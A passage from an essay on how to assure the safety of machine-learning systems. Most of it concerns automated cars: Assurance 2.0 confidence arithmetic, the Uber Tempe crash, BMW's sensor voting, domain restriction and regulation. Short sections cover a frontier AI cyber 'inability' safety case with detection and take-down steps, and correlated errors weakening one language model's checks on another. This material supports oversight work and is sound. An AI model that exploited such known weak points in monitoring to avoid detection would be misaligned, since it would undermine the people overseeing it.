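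Herd and colleagues accept that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it produces. Practitioners tend to be sceptical too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite interviews by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, in which practitioners doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

Expressing doubt in words can also cause problems. Before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the decision to go ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, while engineers had serious doubts they hadn't expressed as numbers.

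### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the critique by calculating confidence only after the argument has passed other tests. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires each step of an argument to follow logically from its subclaims and a "sideclaim" that states the conditions for the step to be valid. For the list of hazards, the sideclaim would be that the list is complete.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, such as the possibility that labellers overlooked people in dark clothing. The developers have to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Small doubts accumulate, so ten minor warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable where a hundred would not be. The argument passes if no credible new information would change the verdict, a standard that Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility.

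Only then do assessors estimate probabilities, to compare arguments or to decide where more evidence would be worth its cost. They have to choose a formula that fits the way the subclaims support the main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts everywhere, but gave this up because the result for the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the content of the argument. Their example of three subclaims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent shows how much the choice matters:

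| How the subclaims support the main claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before (with 89% and 95% for the later ones, if the earlier ones are true) | Multiply the conditional confidences | 76.1% |
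| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| They cover 50, 30 and 20% of the risk | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| The strongest covers everything that the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each removes doubts about the same claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

This order of work deals with some of the counterexamples. Reviewers would reject an argument containing a subclaim with 5 percent confidence before anyone took an average. They would also reject the incomplete list of hazards. Even if they didn't, Assurance 2.0 multiplies by the confidence in the sideclaim, so the result would drop to almost zero. Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss the example with ten smaller subclaims as contrived, because splitting up a body of evidence should leave each part with less support. A simpler reply is that the weights should match the risk each subclaim covers.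 If the ten new subclaims together cover half of the risk, as the original one did, the average stays at 72.5 percent.

But the method still depends on judging subclaims to be true or false before giving them probabilities. A subclaim with 5 percent confidence is easy to reject, but one with 80 percent, like one in Bloomfield and Rushby's own example, is harder to judge. In that example, three hazard situations account for 60, 30 and 10 percent of the risk, and the confidence that the system handles them is 90, 95 and 80 percent respectively. The weighted average of 90.5 percent is a sensible estimate of the chance that the system handles the next hazard it meets, but it can't be the probability that the system handles all three, which is at most 80 percent. A manufacturer that uses the average therefore has to make clear which probability it is claiming.

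Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim can also give odd results. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 percent confidence in a claim and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90 percent. If the two are independent, multiplying the doubts gives 99.5 percent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90 percent, their confidence that the two are independent, and get just under 90 percent, which is less than testing gave alone. This is the same mistake as treating a failed assumption as proof of danger, because it counts confidence in the claim as zero if independence fails. In that case, the manufacturer loses the benefit of combining the evidence but still has the evidence itself. Counting at least 95 percent for that case gives at least $0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95$, or about 99 percent.

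Researchers were still working on these calculations in 2026. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) examines what confidence values mean when they are built up step by step. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) examines how the methods scale to larger arguments.

### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

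In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried out Assurance 2.0 on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They used an existing template for an "inability" argument, which concludes that deploying a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because the model can't give attackers meaningful help. The argument has two branches: that the model wouldn't make attackers better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

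Testing cannot measure how often a new kind of attack will appear, so many of the probabilities have to come from judgement. Barrett and colleagues used language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is hard to arrange with human experts. However, repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and language models trained on much the same text may share mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

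Barrett and colleagues combined the estimates using the two formulas that Bloomfield and Rushby recommended at the time, one multiplying confidences and the other adding doubts. Under either formula, 95 percent confidence in the conclusion of a fragment of the argument with just seven components required about 99.3 percent confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues expected such levels to be very hard to reach for judgements about future events. A complete safety case is much larger. With a hundred necessary components, each would need about 99.95 percent for the same confidence in the conclusion.

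One claim in the argument was that if a model turned out to be dangerous after all, the developer would take the dangerous function out of service within a week. This requires monitoring to detect any new kind of attack within a day, staff to update the safety case within five days, and the developer to take the system offline within one more day. Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in these steps at 48, 81 and 56 percent. The doubts add up to more than 100 percent, which gives a joint confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives about 22 percent.

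Bloomfield and Rushby later revisited this case with their newer formulas and found that none of the more generous ones applied. Each step depends on the success of the one before, and the estimates already account for this, so multiplication is exactly right. The low figure reflects a weak plan, not a pessimistic formula. The developer would gain most by improving detection, which has the lowest confidence. Even perfect detection, however, would raise the total only to about 45 percent.

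A different structure could improve other parts of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting one claim with several diverse arguments, so that it still has support if one fails, and including a probability in the claim itself. A developer might be unable to support "the model poses no cyber risk" with much confidence, but could perhaps support a limit on the probability of damage above a certain amount. A decision-maker would learn more from this weaker claim if the developer had good grounds for it.

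They found credible numbers hard to get, but thought that trying to get them improved the safety case, because it made people look for weak points and decide which to deal with first. They propose ranking defeaters by how likely each is to be correct, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. They also recommend including people from outside the company in the search for defeaters, since developers can miss problems in their own systems.

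## How errors pass through components, operators and organisations

Errors in a car's components can change what it does on the road. Burton and McDermid describe an automated system as a chain of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. They warn that uncertainty can build up along this chain until the system changes its behaviour suddenly or seems to act at random. A later stage can also compensate for an earlier error, as when software ignores a single video frame in which a pedestrian disappears.

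### From a wrong label to a collision

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, described earlier, shows how a perception error can grow. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs it from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
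|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drove on |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Drove on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary, or along the next lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
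| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |

The radar detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 metres away. The car was travelling at 71 km/h, a speed from which it could stop in about 28 metres if it braked at 7 metres per second squared.

The wrong labels needn't have mattered either, since a car should also avoid a bicycle that crosses its path. But each new label made the software restart its prediction without her earlier positions. It then assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so it wrongly predicted where she was going. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

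The decision stage made this worse. Even after the one-second pause, the software didn't brake hard if full braking could only reduce the impact.

Removing the pause and this rule would not have been enough, because the software also limited how quickly braking force could build up. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within those limits, would have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h instead of 63. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. Correcting the error earlier in the chain helps much more. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to expect people to cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

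A separate system might also have compensated for the error. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its standard emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

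Uber had switched this system off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber fixed both problems after the crash, but these problems show that a backup can interfere with the system it is supposed to protect.

### Three sensors and a vote

Carmakers can also guard against false alarms by requiring most of a car's sensors to agree. In an example from BMW's safety framework, Werling and colleagues describe a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian, so no single sensor can prevent braking by missing a pedestrian or cause it with a false alarm.

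Suppose that in 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The framework estimates each miss rate as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of encounters plus two. This gives $p_1 = 1/1002$, $p_2 = 2/1002$ and $p_3 = 3/1002$. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

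The last term is there because the three products each count the case in which all the sensors miss.

The "plus one" prevents a sensor with no recorded errors from being treated as perfect. The raw rates of 0, 1 and 2 in 1,000 would give a result of 2 in a million, about a fifth of 1.1 in 100,000. Even the higher figure is an average estimate, not an upper limit.

BMW would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the whole system. The vote therefore reduces the data required by a factor of roughly 100. Letting any single sensor trigger the brakes would lower the estimated miss rate further, to about 6 in a billion, but a false alarm from any sensor would then brake the car.

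### Conditions that affect several sensors

The saving depends on components failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one shared condition makes several components fail at once. BMW's example reduces this risk by using sensors that work on different physical principles and training their networks on separate data. But Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background.

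Suppose some condition blinds two of the sensors in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The system's miss rate rises from the estimated 1.1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 encounters has less than a 10 percent chance of including the condition. Testers would need about 30,000 encounters in which no two sensors miss together to rule out a shared failure this frequent with 95 percent confidence (by the 3/p rule).

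Thirty thousand encounters would still not be enough to support the original figure. By BMW's formula, estimating a shared failure rate of 1.1 in 100,000 takes about 91,000 encounters, the same number that the vote was supposed to save. Under this voting rule, the whole system fails whenever two sensors miss the same pedestrian, so counting shared misses is the same as testing the whole system. The manufacturer must now show that its sensors fail independently, instead of showing directly that the system rarely fails. This saves testing only if it has other grounds for independence, such as knowledge of how the sensors work.

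A few shared failures are enough to cause the tenfold increase. The average sensor in the example misses about 2 pedestrians in 1,000, so a shared failure in 1 of 10,000 encounters makes up only a twentieth of its misses. The vote is still worthwhile, because the system misses about 18 times fewer pedestrians than the average sensor, although it would miss about 180 times fewer if the sensors failed independently.

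A shared condition can also make sensors fail together without blinding them. Suppose two sensors each miss 1 in 10 pedestrians in heavy spray, which accounts for 1 percent of encounters, and 1 in 1,000 in ordinary weather. Each sensor misses about 2 in 1,000 overall, so an engineer who assumed independence would expect both to miss the same person once in 250,000 encounters. The actual rate is about once in 10,000, even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather.

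If engineers know about the spray, they can estimate the miss rates in spray separately, as the BMW framework recommends for any identified shared cause. A test of 1,000 ordinary encounters would include only about ten in spray, too few for a useful estimate, so the framework adds test-track experiments for rare conditions. These methods make the problem manageable only for shared conditions that someone has identified.

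### Programs and models that fail together

Components built separately don't necessarily fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, with up to eight failing together. The programmers had tended to make similar mistakes on the harder parts of the problem.

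Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

A developer might use one model to check another. Suppose the first model makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100 tasks and the checker overlooks 1 in 100 errors on average. If the checker overlooks the first model's errors at that average rate, 1 in 10,000 tasks will contain an undetected error, but if it overlooks half of them, the rate is 1 in 200. The developer has to measure the checker on the first model's errors, because the checker's average performance does little to predict how many of them it will catch.

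Knight and Leveson's programs all received the same inputs, whereas a camera and a radar measure different things. These results therefore don't show that three different sensors will fail together as often as three programs or language models do. But the experiment is a good reason not to accept separate development or separate training data as sufficient evidence that failures are independent.

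### Carrying uncertainty up to the whole car

A sensor can also detect a pedestrian too late, so the BMW framework records the distance at which each sensor detects an obstacle, not just whether it does. When two of three sensors have to agree, the middle of the three distances determines when the car can start to brake.

The table applies this to the earlier braking model, with a car driving at 50 km/h on a dry road. The detection distances are invented.

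| Detection distances (metres) | Middle distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30 and 5 | 30 | The car stops in time |
| 40, 20 and 5 | 20 | It hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h |
| 40, 15 and 5 | 15 | It hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h |
| 40, 8 and 5 | 8 | It hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h |

In the top row, the vote fully corrects for one sensor's very late detection. The car needs about 21 metres to stop, so further delay has no effect until the middle distance falls below that. Below that distance, each lost metre raises the impact speed.

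Errors at different stages can also share a cause. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery. Suppose rain reduces the middle detection distance from 35 to 25 metres and the braking rate from 7 to 4 metres per second squared. The car could stop in time with either change alone, but with both it hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. An engineer who treated detection and grip as independent would underestimate how often such collisions happen.

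To include such connections, BMW's engineers analyse one hazardous scenario at a time:

1. They run experiments to find out which conditions affect each component.
2. They use data from customers' cars and test vehicles to estimate how often those conditions occur, and which ones tend to occur together.
3. They connect the conditions, sensor errors, braking, impact speed and injuries in a Bayesian network.
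4. They simulate the scenario many times, drawing new conditions and errors each time, and average the resulting injury risk.

The experiments need careful design because some factors matter only in combination. In one of the paper's examples, with artificial data, the angle of a stopped vehicle affects detection only when the approaching car is moving fast. Engineers who varied one factor at a time from a low-speed baseline missed this in 100 experiments, while a design that covered all combinations of the factors revealed it in 96 experiments.

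The paper's main example is a vehicle that has stopped partly in the automated car's lane. Over 100,000 simulated encounters, the risk of a severe or fatal injury is about 5.6 in 100,000 per encounter. The car meets this scenario once every 50 hours, so about 1.1 such injuries are expected per million hours, roughly seven times the example's rate for human drivers in all scenarios combined. The car's speed contributes most to the risk in the simulation, so the engineers limit how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Werling and colleagues warn that they chose the figures in their examples for clarity, so these results are not measurements of BMW's product.

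Subjective logic can weaken confidence in a measurement without predicting any particular accident, whereas this method connects a late detection to an injury and shows engineers where a change would help. The method's main weakness is that its result depends on the network's structure. The simulation's margin of about 1.1 in 100,000 either way covers only the randomness of the simulated draws, so it doesn't widen if the engineers leave out a connection between two components.

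### Operators, managers and regulators

In Tempe, some of the most important connections were between people. Burton and McDermid analyse automated systems in three layers:

- Technical and human factors include the technology and the people who use, supervise or encounter it.
- Management and operations include the organisations that design, run and maintain the system.
- Regulation and governance include laws, standards and the incentives they create.

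A failure can come from interactions within or between these layers even if every component works as intended. Burton and McDermid call this a systemic failure.

Uber's last protection against a software error was the operator in the driving seat. During the trip, she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact, for five seconds. When police recreated the scene, an officer who was driving slowly and knew what to look for could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

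Uber's operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. People who supervise automation that usually works tend to pay less attention, which is called automation complacency. Their attention therefore depends partly on the software's record. If Uber had multiplied the software's failure rate by the rate at which an alert operator misses a hazard, it would have underestimated how often both fail together.

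Management decisions weakened several protections at once. Besides switching off Volvo's braking and relying on the operator in emergencies, Uber cut operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017 so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The software, Volvo's system and the operators all depended on the same managers, although an engineer could have drawn them as separate barriers. An organisation can therefore be a common cause of failure, as heavy spray can.

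Information also failed to pass between parts of the company. Operators said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used moving dummies to train them for this. Yet the software's designers had not accounted for such people.

At the level of government, Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before it tested cars with an operator on board, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the state's insufficient oversight.

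The evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others. Engineers can simulate what Volvo's braking would have done, and the video shows where the operator was looking. But nobody can test what an approval process in Arizona would have changed. Officials might have required a second operator, or they might have approved Uber's plans as they were.

### Explaining accidents and predicting them

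One objection is that such accounts are too easy to write after an accident. In their analysis of the crash, Burton and colleagues list factors such as market pressure, rapid technological change and insufficient competence. Many companies that have had no fatal accidents would also fit that description. To show that the three layers help predict accidents, researchers would have to rate many companies in advance and check whether those with poor ratings had more accidents. Neither Burton and colleagues nor Burton and McDermid report such a test. Burton and McDermid also concede that people may identify many of the warning signs only by analysing the system's behaviour afterwards.

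Before the Tempe crash, there were some warnings in Uber's records of operators' behaviour, though not in its crash statistics. Its test cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phone use, even though it seldom checked. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Hindsight makes these violations look like a clearer warning than they were, because a company receives many reports and most don't precede a death.

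Burton and colleagues also used their framework to anticipate problems with plans to allow automated lane-keeping systems in Britain. Some British motorways display a red X above a closed lane, which drivers must then leave. The regulations for lane-keeping systems didn't mention the sign or require the cars to be able to change lanes. Human drivers might also react unpredictably if they saw an automated car continue past the X.

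Regulators could correct this specific hazard before anyone is hurt. As one remedy, the paper suggests having the road infrastructure coordinate the cars, for example by signalling them all to move in the same direction. It acknowledges that this could create a new common cause of failure, because a security weakness might affect every connected car at once.

So the objection is right that an analysis of the three layers can't supply a failure rate for a safety claim. But it is too strong about hazards, because the analysis can show that a regulation overlooks a sign or that a backup depends on a bored operator. BMW's method can supply a failure rate, but only for the hazards and connections that engineers have put into the network. For example, a standard network of sensors, weather and brakes doesn't include a manager's decision to remove a backup in order to run more cars.

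The two approaches can work together if engineers turn assumptions about people into claims they can check. Burton and colleagues suggest doing this for the performance of safety drivers and how often pedestrians appear on certain kinds of road. Uber could have used recordings it already had to measure how much of the time its operators watched the road.

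## Safety claims that are restricted in scope and revised in use

When a manufacturer can't support a safety claim for driving in general, it can limit the claim to conditions that its engineers understand well. It can let the car drive itself only in those conditions, record what happens, and revise the conditions as evidence comes in. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives roughly this answer to the complexity argument. Burton and Herd want engineers to acknowledge the doubts in an assurance argument and to counteract the remaining risk by limiting how complex the conditions of use are.

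### Restricting the operating domain

In 2024 BMW began offering Personal Pilot L3 in its 7 Series. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver can look away from the road but has to take over when alerted. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* suggests editing emails or streaming videos while the system drives. According to BMWBLOG, the system doesn't work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or at temperatures below 3°C.

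Each restriction reduces what engineers have to show. Motorways have few pedestrians and no crossing traffic, and the low speed makes the remaining hazards easier to handle. The braking model used earlier gives a stopping distance of about 28 metres at 60 km/h, compared with 111 metres at 130 km/h, the recommended speed on German motorways, so the sensors have to be reliable over only a quarter of the distance.

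Werling and colleagues give engineers three ways to deal with a hazard: accept it if the risk is tiny, require the car to avoid it, or change the product's definition so that the hazard becomes rarer or less severe. Changing the definition usually reduces risk the most.

But a narrower domain can also make the acceptance criterion stricter. BMW's framework requires the system to injure people less often than human drivers do in the same conditions, with a safety margin. In easy conditions, human drivers may crash less too. In the framework's illustrative figures, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. Showing by testing alone that a system matches that rate would take 20 million hours without such an injury, by the 3/p rule. If a further restriction left only conditions in which people cause half as many of these injuries per hour, the test would take 40 million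 hours. Restricting the domain therefore helps engineers who argue from an understanding of the hazards much more than those who only count accidents.

The car also has to detect when it leaves the domain. If a system is 100 times more dangerous in rain and fails to detect rain during 1 percent of its operating time, its overall risk is about twice its risk in dry weather. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car in the framework's example stops in its lane, which can endanger the traffic behind.

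The main drawback of restricting a safety claim's scope is that the system becomes less useful. When one simulated scenario exceeded BMW's risk limit, the engineers considered lowering the maximum speed but rejected this because the system would have been available too rarely. The system could run at up to 60 km/h, but BMW still decided to leave it out of the revised 7 Series in 2026, shortly after Mercedes-Benz made a similar decision. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) explains that the technology is expensive and usable in few situations, and BMWBLOG reports that demand was too low for the system to be profitable.

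These were commercial reasons, and Werling and colleagues had reported that the system was operating within expected norms. So the withdrawal doesn't count against the safety claim, but it suggests that a domain narrow enough to support such a claim can be too narrow for the system to sell. BMW is now concentrating on systems that require drivers to keep watching the road. Their software is easier to assure, but the safety of the car again depends on people staying alert while automation does most of the driving.

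Burton and McDermid suggest that regulators consider the complexity of the task before they permit a system. Regulators would ask how confidently engineers can specify safe behaviour, how well they understand the system, and whether they can detect rising risk in operation. By these criteria, a function that reads road signs and warns about speed limits is easier to assure than pedestrian recognition for automated driving in cities. Burton and McDermid expect such assessments to compare a new system with familiar ones.

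### The inner and outer loops

Burton and Herd describe development as an inner loop, which engineers repeat until they have enough evidence for an assurance argument:

1. They derive requirements for the network from the requirements for the whole car.
2. They collect data, train the network and evaluate it.
3. They analyse which errors could violate the requirements and what causes those errors.
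4. They add data, change the design or add requirements, and then repeat the cycle.

Burton and Herd add the explicit safety analysis in step 3 to the usual cycle of training and testing. For the pedestrian detector, this analysis might show that most dangerous misses involve people in reflective jackets. The engineers could then collect images of people in such jackets and add a separate requirement for detecting them, rather than trying to raise the average score.

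Sometimes the network still doesn't meet its requirements after many iterations. The engineers then have to tell the car's designers what the network can't do, so that they can add another sensor or restrict where the car drives. Somebody also has to check the assurance argument before release, and if it has a gap, the engineers begin another iteration.

The outer loop starts once the car is in use. If experience confirms the engineers' assumptions, the manufacturer can propose looser restrictions, but must repeat the assurance process first. If experience contradicts an assumption or reveals a new triggering condition, the manufacturer may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until a new argument is ready. Any update also needs evidence that fixing one weakness hasn't made another unacceptably worse.

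BMW's framework includes a small version of this loop. In one example, a team works around the clock to analyse every case in which a customer's car brings itself to a safe stop. If unexpected incidents cluster on one stretch of road, the manufacturer can switch the system off only there.

The outer loop is better at justifying restrictions than expansion. A manufacturer needs to know how the system performs in rain before permitting its use there, and a thousand accident-free trips in dry weather provide little evidence of that. One way to learn more is "shadow mode", in which the software processes real scenes and proposes actions while a person drives. Without putting pedestrians at risk from the software's mistakes, this can show whether the detector finds them in the rain. It can't fully show how the car would drive, because the software's decisions don't affect what happens next.

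### Causal models of the operating domain

To decide which restriction would help, engineers need to know what causes failures as well as what tends to accompany them. A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a random term. For a pedestrian detector, a very small model might be

$$W=U_1,\qquad V=f(W,U_2),\qquad M=g(W,V,U_3)$$

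Here $W$ is the weather, $V$ is the car's speed, $M$ indicates whether the detector misses a pedestrian, and the $U$ terms stand for everything else. The second equation represents cars slowing down in fog. To predict the effect of fixing the car's speed, engineers replace that equation with a constant and leave the others unchanged.

The difference matters because raw data can point the wrong way. Suppose fog is present in 10 percent of encounters. Cars drive slowly in 80 percent of the foggy encounters and 20 percent of the clear ones. The detector misses this many pedestrians per 1,000:

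| Speed | Clear weather | Fog | All recorded encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Fast | 2 | 20 | 2.5 |

Slow driving looks more dangerous in the last column only because so much of it happens in fog. If every car drove slowly, the miss rate would be $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$ per 1,000, down from the current rate of about 2.8. An engineer who relied on the last column might reject a restriction that would prevent about a third of the misses.

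The calculation works only if the model accurately represents what happens on the road. If nobody had recorded fog, a model in which slow driving causes misses would fit the data well, and collecting more of the same data would not expose the mistake. Engineers can test part of a model by intervening, for example by driving at fixed speeds in artificial fog on a test track. They can't do this for every relationship, or for a cause that nobody has thought of.

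It is still unclear how faithful a model must be to support a safety claim. BMW's framework compares a sample of simulated encounters with the real vehicle's behaviour, which can reveal errors in the modelled conditions. But Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no method for identifying hazards that can be called complete. They also warn that automated cars may change how often dangerous scenarios occur. A causal model that was accurate before launch may therefore need revision afterwards, which is another reason to monitor the cars.

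### Updating confidence in a cone detector

Monitoring helps only if engineers know how a new observation should change a claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues propose a method for working this out. They demonstrate it in a driving simulator, on a network that detects traffic cones as part of a function that recognises motorway construction sites.

The method starts from a test in which the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With the usual prior weight of 2, subjective logic turns these counts into a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

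The next step is to attach a safety performance indicator to the claim. This is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence against a particular claim. The term comes from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Here the monitor checks each video frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

The monitor then groups the frames into windows of ten. A window without violations produces the opinion $(10/12, 0, 2/12)$, and a window with one violation produces $(9/12, 1/12, 2/12)$. The update rule is

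$$\omega' = \neg\omega_{\text{window}} \boxtimes (\omega \oplus \omega_{\text{window}})$$

Here $\omega$ is the current opinion about the claim. The operation $\oplus$ adds the window's evidence to the existing evidence, and $\boxtimes$ then moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the window.

The table shows one update from the original test result, calculated by assuming that the share of belief that moves equals the window's disbelief. It leaves out the extra uncertainty the researchers add by judgement.

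| Violations in the window | Belief after adding the evidence | Belief after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.60% | 95.60% |
| 1 | 95.55% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 95.4% | 55.6% |

A clean window raises belief by about 0.02 percentage points, while a single violation cuts it by 8 points. By the same calculation, undoing that cut would take about 440 clean windows. In the simulations, belief also fell after violations and recovered slowly. A short night-time run left considerable uncertainty because it supplied little evidence.

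The penalty is a deliberate departure from Bayesian updating, which would only add the evidence. Under the Bayesian rule, nine good frames and one violation could raise confidence in a detector with a poor record. The researchers want every violation to have an immediate effect, because it may mean the claim no longer holds.

The drawback is that belief no longer estimates how often the detector works. If one frame in every hundred kept violating the threshold, the rule as calculated here would eventually push belief towards zero, because each clean window counts for less as the record grows, while each penalty still removes a twelfth of the belief. Belief also depends on the window length. One violation in 100 frames leaves it at about 88 percent with ten-frame windows but about 95 percent with a single 100-frame window. I would therefore treat the number as an alarm that prompts engineers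 to investigate.

The threshold can also hide problems. A detector that missed four of every ten cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in the detector would rise. Frames with no cones also count as successes, so driving along an empty road would appear to confirm that the detector finds cones. The researchers acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning.

Two of the method's assumptions are harder to satisfy on real roads than in simulation. The first is that the position of every cone is known. The simulator supplies these positions, but a car's manufacturer would need another sensor, or people to label recordings later, and either could miss the same cones as the detector. The second is that windows are independent, but a cone hidden behind a lorry in one window may well be hidden in the next. The researchers plan to model this dependence in future work.

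### What companies and regulators accept

Manufacturers already sell automated driving without settling all these questions. Most of the main schemes rely on an argument that somebody reviews, often combined with a comparison with human drivers, and none requires a mathematical proof that the car is safe.

Waymo argues for the absence of unreasonable risk in a safety case that it reviews itself before each release. The case covers hazards from the car's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the taxi service. Crash rates are part of the evidence, but no single rate is decisive. UL 4600 also centres on a safety case. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues report that, under this standard, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself is valid. The standard sets no required accident rate.

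The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and match or exceed a competent human driver. They also need audited safety management and continuous monitoring after launch. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives January 2027.

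Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts. One binds the places that apply it, such as the European Union and Japan, which recognise one another's approvals. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt. Under both, an approval authority or other assessor reviews the manufacturer's safety case. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

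The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Burton and McDermid describe them as combining tests in fixed scenarios, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept, and reports from operation. They also cite an EU target of around one hazardous event per 10 million hours.

CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the standard under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The government consulted on ten draft principles until September 2026, and *Automated vehicles* (2026) says the government will use the final principles to decide which vehicles to authorise.

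The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, had proposed a voluntary evaluation scheme in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). In January 2026, NHTSA asked in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) for comments on the UN template, which requires a valid safety case.

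| Scheme | Main form of claim | Rate or human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Argument that the company reviews before each release | Crash rates compared with human drivers, as supporting evidence |
| UL 4600 | Safety case with valid evidence | No set rate |
| UN rules of 2026 | Safety case that an authority or assessor reviews | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver |
| EU rules of 2022 | Assessed safety concept plus scenario tests | Target of about one hazardous event per 10 million hours |
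| Britain | Authorisation under safety principles, still in draft in mid-2026 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers |
| US federal rules | No specific requirement as of May 2026 | None |

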